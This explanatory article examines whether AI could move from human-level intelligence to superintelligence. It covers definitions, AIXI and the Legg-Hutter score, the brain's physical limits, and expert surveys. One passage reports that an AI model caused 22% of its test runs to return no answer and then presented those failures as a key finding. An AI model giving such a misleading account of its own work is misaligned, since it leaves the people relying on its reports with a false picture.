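# Whether AI can go from human-level to far greater intelligence

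## What human-level intelligence and superintelligence mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of any human. Human-level AI, a nearer goal, would be about as capable as a typical person across most mental tasks. Researchers and companies often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People disagree about whether anyone could get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Some doubt that a mind far above the human level could exist. Others accept that it could, but doubt that human engineers, or AI systems doing their work, would ever find a way to build it that they could afford.

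People have expected machines to pass the human level for about as long as AI research has existed, but the term AGI is newer. George Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) how a small group of researchers rallied around it during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field. They assumed that AGI would grow into superintelligence, because they saw no reason why intelligence should peak with humans. "The human level is an arbitrary point," one of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser. Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which makes it hard to ask how the two are connected.

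The leading AI systems today are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and other output in response to instructions. Developers make these models through training, in which a computer works through enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so halving the calculations a task needs increases effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones.

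*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. This figure is the product, rounded down, of three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms.

### Human-level AI

Calling an AI "human-level" means comparing it with some kind of human, and writers choose different ones. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the comparison. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) requires more skill across a narrower range of tasks. His AGI is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual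 tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealings with other people and, as he concedes, most actual jobs.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection. People differ by culture, schooling, stage of life and available tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine a person's abilities into one level. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot ground a theoretical definition. That seems right, and a theorem about AGI would fail without such a definition. The question of whether AI can go far beyond people is less affected, because it only requires human-level AI and superintelligence to be so far apart that any sensible choice of tasks and people would distinguish them.

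*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes testing AI systems and a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, then comparing each system with the human median on each faculty. This gives each system a profile of ten results instead of a single verdict. The tests need to be repeated because the same system can perform very differently on the same task from one attempt to the next.

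### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the word for any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Breadth matters as much as performance in this definition. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but isn't superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman in single domains, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude both from superintelligence. A system can also be general without being very capable. The first large language models were general but, as Musser puts it, "barely articulate".

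Bostrom described three possible forms of superintelligence. One, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

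A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general domains. Large corporations are the nearest thing to it today, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. A collective does best on work that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better.

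A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. In Bostrom's analogy, it would be to people roughly what people are to chimpanzees, which would still not do algebra if they had more time or more companions.

These forms are hard to put on one scale. The researcher Katja Grace illustrates this in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes on Bostrom's chapter, with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, which would make the differences matter less in the long run.

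The phrase "greatly exceeds" doesn't specify by how much. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter bar in a study published in June 2026 and revised later that year. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also need at most about a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts working for ten years contribute 100,000 years of labor, and the system would have to outperform them within about a year. It would have to do so on virtually all tasks, not only those that suit computers.

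The 2010 date keeps the standard fixed. People with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise rise as these improve. In the extreme case, a group of experts could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and handing it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts could not do this with 2010 technology and ten years to work.

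The study compares superintelligence with groups of people because the line between one AI system and many is unclear. A developer can run millions of copies of the same model at once. In the study, such a collective can count as a single superintelligence, so it would be strange to compare it with one person.

Genewein and colleagues also considered another test, in which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the result. They did not adopt it, partly because it could be much harder to meet if people who use AI remain useful even when the AI is far above human level.

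A system could fall well short of DeepMind's bar and still be more capable overall than any one person. A system that only matched human experts, but did so in every field, would be unlike anyone who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI (artificial superintelligence). A system could also meet Bostrom's definition by far surpassing every individual, yet still achieve less than a research field of thirty thousand people. The claim that AI will stall near the human level is therefore stronger than the claim that it will never reach DeepMind's bar.

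### Intelligence as a continuum

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal counterpart to these informal definitions, the Legg-Hutter score. It is based on the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts, and an environment is anything that responds to those acts and gives rewards, such as a game of chess or a job. The score is the agent's average performance over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

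The calculation multiplies the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in each environment by a weight for that environment, then adds up the results. The weight depends on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, so an agent that acts on this principle will tend to do well.

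The weights in this calculation can only be approximated, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), accept that the score is a theoretical definition and is not suited to evaluating real systems directly. It also covers a vast number of tasks that no person would ever care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this too broad could include only tasks that people care about now or will in the future, though the score would then lose some of its mathematical guarantees.

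The Legg-Hutter score treats intelligence as a continuum, because it is a number that can rise by small amounts. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, has only two outcomes, pass and fail. The typical person and every AI system fall somewhere on the Legg-Hutter scale, with a theoretical best agent named AIXI at the top. The definition gives human-level intelligence no special status, which is why Genewein and colleagues do not set exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence and require only a large difference in score between them. A continuous scale does not show how hard it is to move up, and some stretches may be much harder than others.

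### Why the human level is a blurred line

AI systems improve unevenly, so they are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Researchers call such abilities "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues measured this in 2025 with a test of ten abilities, worth ten points each, on which a well-educated adult would score 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, now several generations old, scored 57, with full marks on two abilities and zero on another.

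Such a system becomes human-level only when its weakest important abilities reach human level. By then, its stronger abilities will have improved further. So the first AI system to match people nearly everywhere will already exceed them in many areas, as Genewein and colleagues also conclude. Some of this advantage comes from being software. Language models can take in several books in seconds, and developers can copy a finished model as often as their computers allow. A thousand copies of an exactly human-level system would together be more than human-level.

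The gaps that remain in 2026 are mostly in judgment. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful junior researcher would probably have caught the mistake. Mollick saw a milder lapse in judgment when he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course from 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model fixed it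 within minutes of his complaint but had not noticed the problem on its own.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems match or beat human experts at many tasks people do on a computer, and have settled well-known open problems in mathematics. They are still unreliable at open-ended work. Hong tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Mollick says the strongest systems are "almost" human-level AI, but whether they count depends on the definition.

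In September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both went further, saying in effect that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Goertzel, who had been using GPT-6 Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. In Bostrom's terms, that is a gain in speed, not quality.

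Unevenness also matters for superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability in virtually all domains. A system could be far better than every mathematician and still fall short of superintelligence for years because its judgment was ordinary. Exceptional results in one field show that AI can pass the human level there, but they are weaker evidence about the abilities that lag behind.

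## The difference between possible in principle and achievable

Disagreements about whether AI will go far beyond the human level often mix up three claims:

- Superintelligence is possible in principle: no law of physics, logic or computation rules it out.
- Superintelligence is achievable from human-level AI: there is a route that designers, human or machine, can both find and afford.
- Superintelligence would come quickly: designers would get there soon after human-level AI, for example within two years.

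Superintelligence can come quickly only if it is achievable, and it is achievable only if it is possible. But it could be possible without being achievable, or achievable but slow to arrive. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would refute all three claims, while a proof that it takes a century of work would refute only the claim that it will come quickly. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is 60% likely within thirty years of human-level AI must think it at least 60% likely to be achievable and at least 60% likely to be possible.

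"Achievable" describes what designers could do, even if they never do it. Superintelligence could still be achievable if governments banned the work, for example. Calling something achievable also doesn't mean it can be done by a particular date. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, made a similar distinction by asking separately how much more capable than people AI could become and how much time and how many resources that would take.

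### Finding a route and affording it

Chess shows how much "possible" and "achievable" can differ. Every game ends after a finite number of moves, so a perfect way to play exists, a result usually credited to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913. The proof works backwards from the final positions, each labelled a win, a loss or a draw for the player whose turn it would be. A position one move earlier is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, and otherwise a draw. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position, and a player who follows the labels never makes a mistake.

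A student could write a program to solve chess by labeling every legal position as a win, loss or draw under perfect play, but no computer could finish running it. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that labeled a billion billion positions per second would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ years, which is over a billion times the age of the universe. In checkers, shortcuts let Jonathan Schaeffer's team prove in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw by examining only a small fraction of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. No known shortcut reduces the work enough to solve chess.

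Physics seems to allow a space elevator, but nobody knows how to build one. It would be a cable running from the equator to beyond the height of geostationary satellites, about 36,000 kilometers up, so that vehicles could climb into orbit. A steel cable would snap under its own weight. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, are in theory light and strong enough, but when chemists at Tsinghua University grew exceptionally long ones in 2013, the longest were about half a meter. Until somebody works out how to make a cable tens of thousands of kilometers long from them, nobody can say what it would cost.

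Superintelligence has to exceed people by a wide margin, but it doesn't have to be perfect, so perfect chess is a poor model for it in that respect. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without playing perfectly. Perfect chess is more like AIXI, the theoretical best agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale. No computer can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues describe it as a limit that increasingly powerful systems could approach.

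What designers can find and afford also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Human-level AI would also increase the number of designers, since developers could run many copies of it as researchers. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that designers could probably improve whatever method produces human-level AI until it produces something more intelligent.

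### The missing example

The human brain proves that human-level intelligence can exist in ordinary matter. It runs on about 20 watts, so such intelligence doesn't need much power. Engineers may still be unable to build its equal, because the brain evolved through a very long process that no laboratory can repeat. But they can study it as a working example and perhaps copy it.

No such example exists for general intelligence far above the human level. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft paper from Stellenbosch University, discusses copying the brain, which is possible in principle but far beyond present engineering. Without a full theory of how the brain works, building a replica might be the best way to get human-like AI, but even a perfect replica would leave open how to get from there to superintelligence.

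The lack of an existing example is weak evidence that something is impossible. No animal flies faster than sound, but aircraft have done so since 1947. Birds showed that flight was possible, and engineers then used aerodynamic theory to surpass them. AI developers have less theory to guide them, so they have reason to ask whether anything that already exists could stand in for an example of far greater than human intelligence.

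Organizations are one example of how to achieve intellectual output far above an individual's. A large company can design an airliner, which no single person could do, and adding people and organizing them well is a familiar way to build that ability. Developers of human-level AI could do the same with copies of their system, which could share memories and lessons directly instead of explaining them in words. This is a large part of why Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when collectives are counted.

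But every idea in an organization must first occur to one of its members, and some problems cannot be divided into parts. Organizations are therefore much better evidence that collective superintelligence is achievable than that quality superintelligence is. They are no evidence that AI can meet DeepMind's stricter standard, which requires exceeding what large organizations can do.

Superhuman programs for chess, Go and protein structure show that machines can pass the human level in those fields, and that designers could find a way to do it with the resources they had. The game-playing programs learn from a clear result, because each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that people become true experts in some professions, such as chess, test piloting and weather forecasting, but barely improve in others, such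 as clinical psychology, stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Much of the difference came from feedback, since a forecaster learns the next day whether it rained but an analyst may never learn whether a judgment was right. Superintelligence would have to do far better than people in both kinds of profession, and game-playing programs are evidence only about the kind with clear feedback.

The general-purpose models of 2026 come closer. Genewein and colleagues list results from such systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the widely used Linux operating system. These tasks are much more varied than Go, though most still have answers that a computer can check. The results make it harder to believe that superhuman performance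 needs a separate program for every field, but they do not show that such performance extends to work in which nobody can check the answer.

### Who denies which claim

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who do not. Skeptics often disagree with one another about which claim is wrong, so sorting people by the claim they deny produces different groups.

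Fisher and Severini read the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as holding that intelligence can emerge only from biological evolution, which would make even human-level AI impossible. On this view, superintelligence could come only from biology, for example through modified brains. But Searle's best-known argument is about whether a program understands anything. A machine that understood nothing could still outperform people at every task, and the usual definition of superintelligence requires only performance.

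Others, such as the physicist David Deutsch and the writer Kevin Kelly, accept that AI could reach human level but deny, for different reasons, that intelligence far above that level is possible. If either is right, there is no need to ask how AI would get far beyond human level or how quickly.

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that when there is no good information about what the right outcome is, AI models mostly learn from how people act in similar situations, and that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance." This would block superintelligence if imitation were the only way to train AI, but systems can also learn from the results of their own actions. Genewein and colleagues think that such data may make up for a shortage of human data. Acemoglu also limited his economic forecast to ten years, so he is better described as withholding judgment on the longer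 term than as denying that superintelligence is achievable.

Most arguments about growth concern speed. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, questions whether rapid growth can be sustained. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that trends which look exponential are really S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machine and human intelligence to merge in the 2040s, replies that they disagree only about how long the leveling off will take. Superintelligence would still be achievable if the curve leveled off far above the human level, so Modis's argument counts against it only if the curve flattens early. It is hard to predict where a curve will flatten. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to stabilize at around 72%, but by 2025 it was about 92% in the United States and still rising.

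Many academics doubt that the transition would be fast. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

People who expect a quick step have recently become more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They mean, roughly, that a company would choose its automated researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without any AI. They had revised their forecast after the research organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI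 had caused about 80% of the acceleration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. If these forecasts come true, they will largely settle the argument about whether far greater intelligence is achievable. Until then, the forecasts themselves depend on that argument, because AI research is only one domain.

### How arguments slide from one claim to another

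The claims are so closely related that evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Ben Goertzel's remark that the human level is an "arbitrary point" is a reason to think that higher levels are possible, but it isn't evidence about what reaching them would take. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge went from possible to achievable more openly. As Fisher and Severini recount, Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be surer that superintelligent machines would come than of how they would come about, and that the process was "not important". But showing that superintelligence is achievable requires examining the process, since it may turn out to be too hard to discover or too expensive.

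Skeptics make the opposite mistake. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* grants that human-level AI seems possible in principle and asks whether the same reasoning applies to superintelligence. This is a good question, because the human brain is evidence only that human-level intelligence is possible. The paper accepts that a "maximally intelligent" system, superior along every dimension of intelligence, is logically possible. It then gives three reasons why such a system would not help much with urgent problems: nobody knows how to build it, it is even less clear how to get there from current systems, and it would need enormous computing power and time. These reasons all concern achievability or speed, yet the paper concludes that there is currently "no reason to be confident that SI is even possible".

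One of the paper's arguments does bear on possibility. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at different things, so intelligence may have many dimensions instead of a single scale, and more of it may not always be useful. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that goes up, but it does not rule out superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which need not be maximally intelligent. The paper's main recommendation is not to worsen climate change in the hope that superintelligence will fix it, and this needs only the weaker conclusion that help might not arrive in time.

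The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because prediction is limited. Small errors grow as one looks further ahead, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some point extra computing power no longer helps. Such a limit counts against superintelligence only if it is close to the human level. Sotala accepts that predictions have limits but points out that people need not be near them, and that getting from below the human level to above it need not take long.

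### What surveys of experts measure

For a long time, surveys of AI researchers mostly asked about human-level AI, so they are limited evidence of which other claims experts accept. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

The best-known early survey about progress beyond human-level AI is from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents to assume that an AI would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow. The median estimates were 10% within two years of that point and 75% within thirty years.

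A larger series of surveys has asked a similar question since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the newest edition, from 2024, and its title describes the researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The table gives medians from Müller and Bostrom's survey and the first three editions of the later series. Most questions in the 2023 edition went to only some respondents.

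| Survey | Respondents | What the AI would have to do | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Be vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | The same | 10% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 10% | 60% |

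Both questions have deadlines, so they measure how fast respondents expect progress to be. The answers also give a minimum for achievability, since a respondent who thinks there is a 60% chance of such AI within thirty years must think it at least 60% likely to be achievable. The other 40% could reflect slower progress, a permanent ceiling, or a decision not to build the system, and the answers don't show which. None of these questions asked whether superintelligence is possible in principle.

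Grace and colleagues also use a higher starting point than Müller and Bostrom. They count from when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is already above human level. The fall from 75% to 50% or 60% therefore doesn't show that experts became more doubtful about the same step.

Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument for a fast step. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2023 gave this an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median estimates of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress were 20% within two years of the starting point and 80% within thirty years. These answers concern AI's effects on technology, so they are only indirect evidence about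 how intelligent AI would become.

Müller and Bostrom's higher figure depends heavily on who answered. Only 170 of the 549 people they invited responded, and Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median for thirty years was 90%. The median was 50% among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only these 29 were leading experts in AI.

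The later surveys have a broader sample, but the answers still depend on the wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2116, although the two should arrive at about the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, so there is no way to check how well calibrated these experts are.

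Some narrower forecasts can now be checked. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI was solving long-standing problems within about three years. Genewein and colleagues list several results, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The experts expected much slower progress than occurred, which is a reason not to read much into their low figures for a quick step from human-level to far greater intelligence.

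## Whether intelligence far above the human level is possible in principle

The case that superintelligence is possible usually begins with the brain's physical limits. A human brain has to fit inside a skull small enough for birth, run on about 20 watts, and use neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second. A machine can fill a building and draw as much power as its owners will pay for. A modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times the peak rate of a neuron. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom making this comparison. He added that the brain can do at most about a hundred operations in a row in under a second, so it must do an enormous number of things at once.

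### Signals and energy

Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 meters per second. Light travels at 300 million meters per second, which is 2.5 million times as fast. Signal speed affects how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a signal has five milliseconds to cross the whole system. In that time a nerve signal covers 60 centimeters, while light covers 1,500 kilometers.

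The figure of 120 meters per second is high for signals inside the head. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, a microscope study of nerve fibers, cites a top speed of 27 meters per second for fibers in the cortex of monkeys. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, measured signals in 17 patients with electrodes in their brains and found many slow connections and a few fast ones. Thicker fibers are faster, but *The brain timewise* points out that thickening all of them would make the brain too big for birth. Signals in computer wiring travel at roughly half the speed of light, so they are still several million times faster than signals in the brain.

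Physics also sets a minimum energy cost for some kinds of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020). Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, so it would be enough to erase

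20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Nobody knows how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, used the signals between neurons to estimate how much would be enough to match it. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections, and he assumed that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arriving at connections every second. Allowing up to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal, he concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would plausibly be enough, and that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough.

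Landauer's limit is about seven million times this best guess, but one arithmetic operation usually erases more than one bit. Carlsmith calculates that with today's designs for multiplication circuits, 20 watts would allow at most about 10¹⁹ operations per second. This is still 10,000 times his best guess and 100 times the top of his range.

These estimates could be badly wrong. The physicist David Wolpert said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. They got these figures by simulating neurons arranged in spheres and counting the firing patterns the model could produce,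 so the figures depend heavily on whether real brains use all those patterns. *Brain activity and cognition* concludes instead that neural processing is far from Landauer's limit, partly because neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work. Even if Ma and Guo are right, a machine could use more power than a brain does, and a one-gigawatt data center uses the same amount of power as 50 million brains.

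Jacob Cannell makes a more practical case for the brain's efficiency in *Brain Efficiency*. Real devices need extra energy to keep errors rare and to send signals along wires. Allowing for this, he finds the brain within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for its size. He also thinks the brain's slowness is justified, because energy use rises with speed. A device like the brain that needed 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would need about 10 megawatts at a billion.

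*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that these limits come from familiar engineering, not from physics. For example, moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, and superconducting wires could avoid most of the energy loss. Cannell answered that he was discussing only conventional computers and agreed that more exotic ones could eventually do better. His argument therefore bears mainly on how quickly AI could improve.

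Even Cannell's figures do not rule out very fast minds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse. Transistors can switch a billion times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so the computer could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The calculation leaves out the steps that determine whether a neuron fires. If Cannell is right about energy, a brain-like device running at that speed would use about 100 kilowatts, much less than a large data center.

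Today's computers are far less energy-efficient than the brain. The supercomputer Frontier used 21 megawatts to perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the brain does 10¹⁵, it gets roughly 600 times as many operations from each joule. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more energy than civilization can supply, but accepts that it is possible in principle. Better chips or software could remove this obstacle by reducing the energy needed.

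### Why more computation is not automatically more intelligence

Sperm whales have brains about five times as large as human ones, but nobody thinks they are five times as intelligent. Likewise, computers need the right software as well as computing power. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need about 1,200 times as much computing power to look ahead one more move for each side. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess. Programs have improved mostly by searching more cleverly, for example by learning to recognize which moves are worth considering.

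The physical argument is strongest for speed and collective superintelligence. If software can already think as well as a person, faster computers will make it think faster, and more computers will run more copies. So if human-level AI is possible and machines can far exceed the brain's computing power, there is little reason to think either form is impossible. But running a mind ten thousand times faster would not by itself give it better ideas.

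Bostrom bases his argument for quality superintelligence on limits in the brain's design. People can keep only about four or five items in mind at once, and a machine with a larger working memory might grasp relationships that people have to work out piece by piece. Vision takes a huge amount of computation, but people see without effort because the brain has specialized machinery for it. The brain has no such machinery for programming or engineering, and a mind that had it might find those subjects as easy as people find seeing. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much better such a mind would be.

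### What AIXI proves

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, provides the closest thing to a mathematical argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent that treats every environment a computer could simulate as one it might be in. It first weights these environments as the Legg-Hutter score does, updates the weights after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it could learn later.

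Suppose that only two possibilities remain, with shortest descriptions of 10 and 12 bits, and that both fit the observations equally well. The simpler one is four times as likely because its description is two bits shorter, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. One button gives a reward of 1 if the simpler possibility is true, and another gives 1 if the other is true. Pressing the first button yields 0.8 on average. If AIXI could give up 0.05 of reward to find out which possibility is true, it would do that first, because it could then press the right button and end up with 0.95. If it were already 98% confident, it would press the corresponding button immediately, for an expected reward of 0.98. AIXI explores whenever doing so raises its expected reward, so it doesn't need curiosity as a separate goal.

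The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average, which limits how quickly any mind can learn from data. A specialist can still beat AIXI in a particular environment.

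AIXI is only weak evidence about machines that people could build, because no computer can run it. Running it would require knowing which of infinitely many programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Programs can approximate AIXI, but the simplest approximations test candidate programs one after another, and each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates. Genewein and colleagues say that such methods need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. The theory therefore describes an upper limit on intelligence but doesn't show how close a real machine could get to it.

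The gap between people and AIXI is also less impressive than it sounds, because the score counts so many tasks that nobody cares about. In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives the example of finding the two pixels on a television screen that are the same color. A machine could score far above people by excelling at such tasks without being much better at science or business.

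### Limits on any mind

Even a superintelligence would face limits, most of which Genewein and colleagues list:

- Nothing can send a signal faster than light, and physics also limits how much information a given space can hold and how fast matter can compute.
- Some problems seem to need exponentially more computation as they get larger, at least in the worst case. Good approximate solutions are often much cheaper.
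- No program can determine whether every other program will finish, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.
- Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict far ahead. If small errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days.
- Nobody can work out a fact that the available evidence leaves open, and some experiments take a long time however fast the experimenter thinks.

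In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly argues that progress requires experiments as well as intelligence. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and argues that nobody could cure cancer just by reading and thinking about existing research. The need for experiments is a good reason not to expect a superintelligence to solve every problem at once. But it does not limit how intelligent a system could be, since some scientists learn much more than others from the same experiments.

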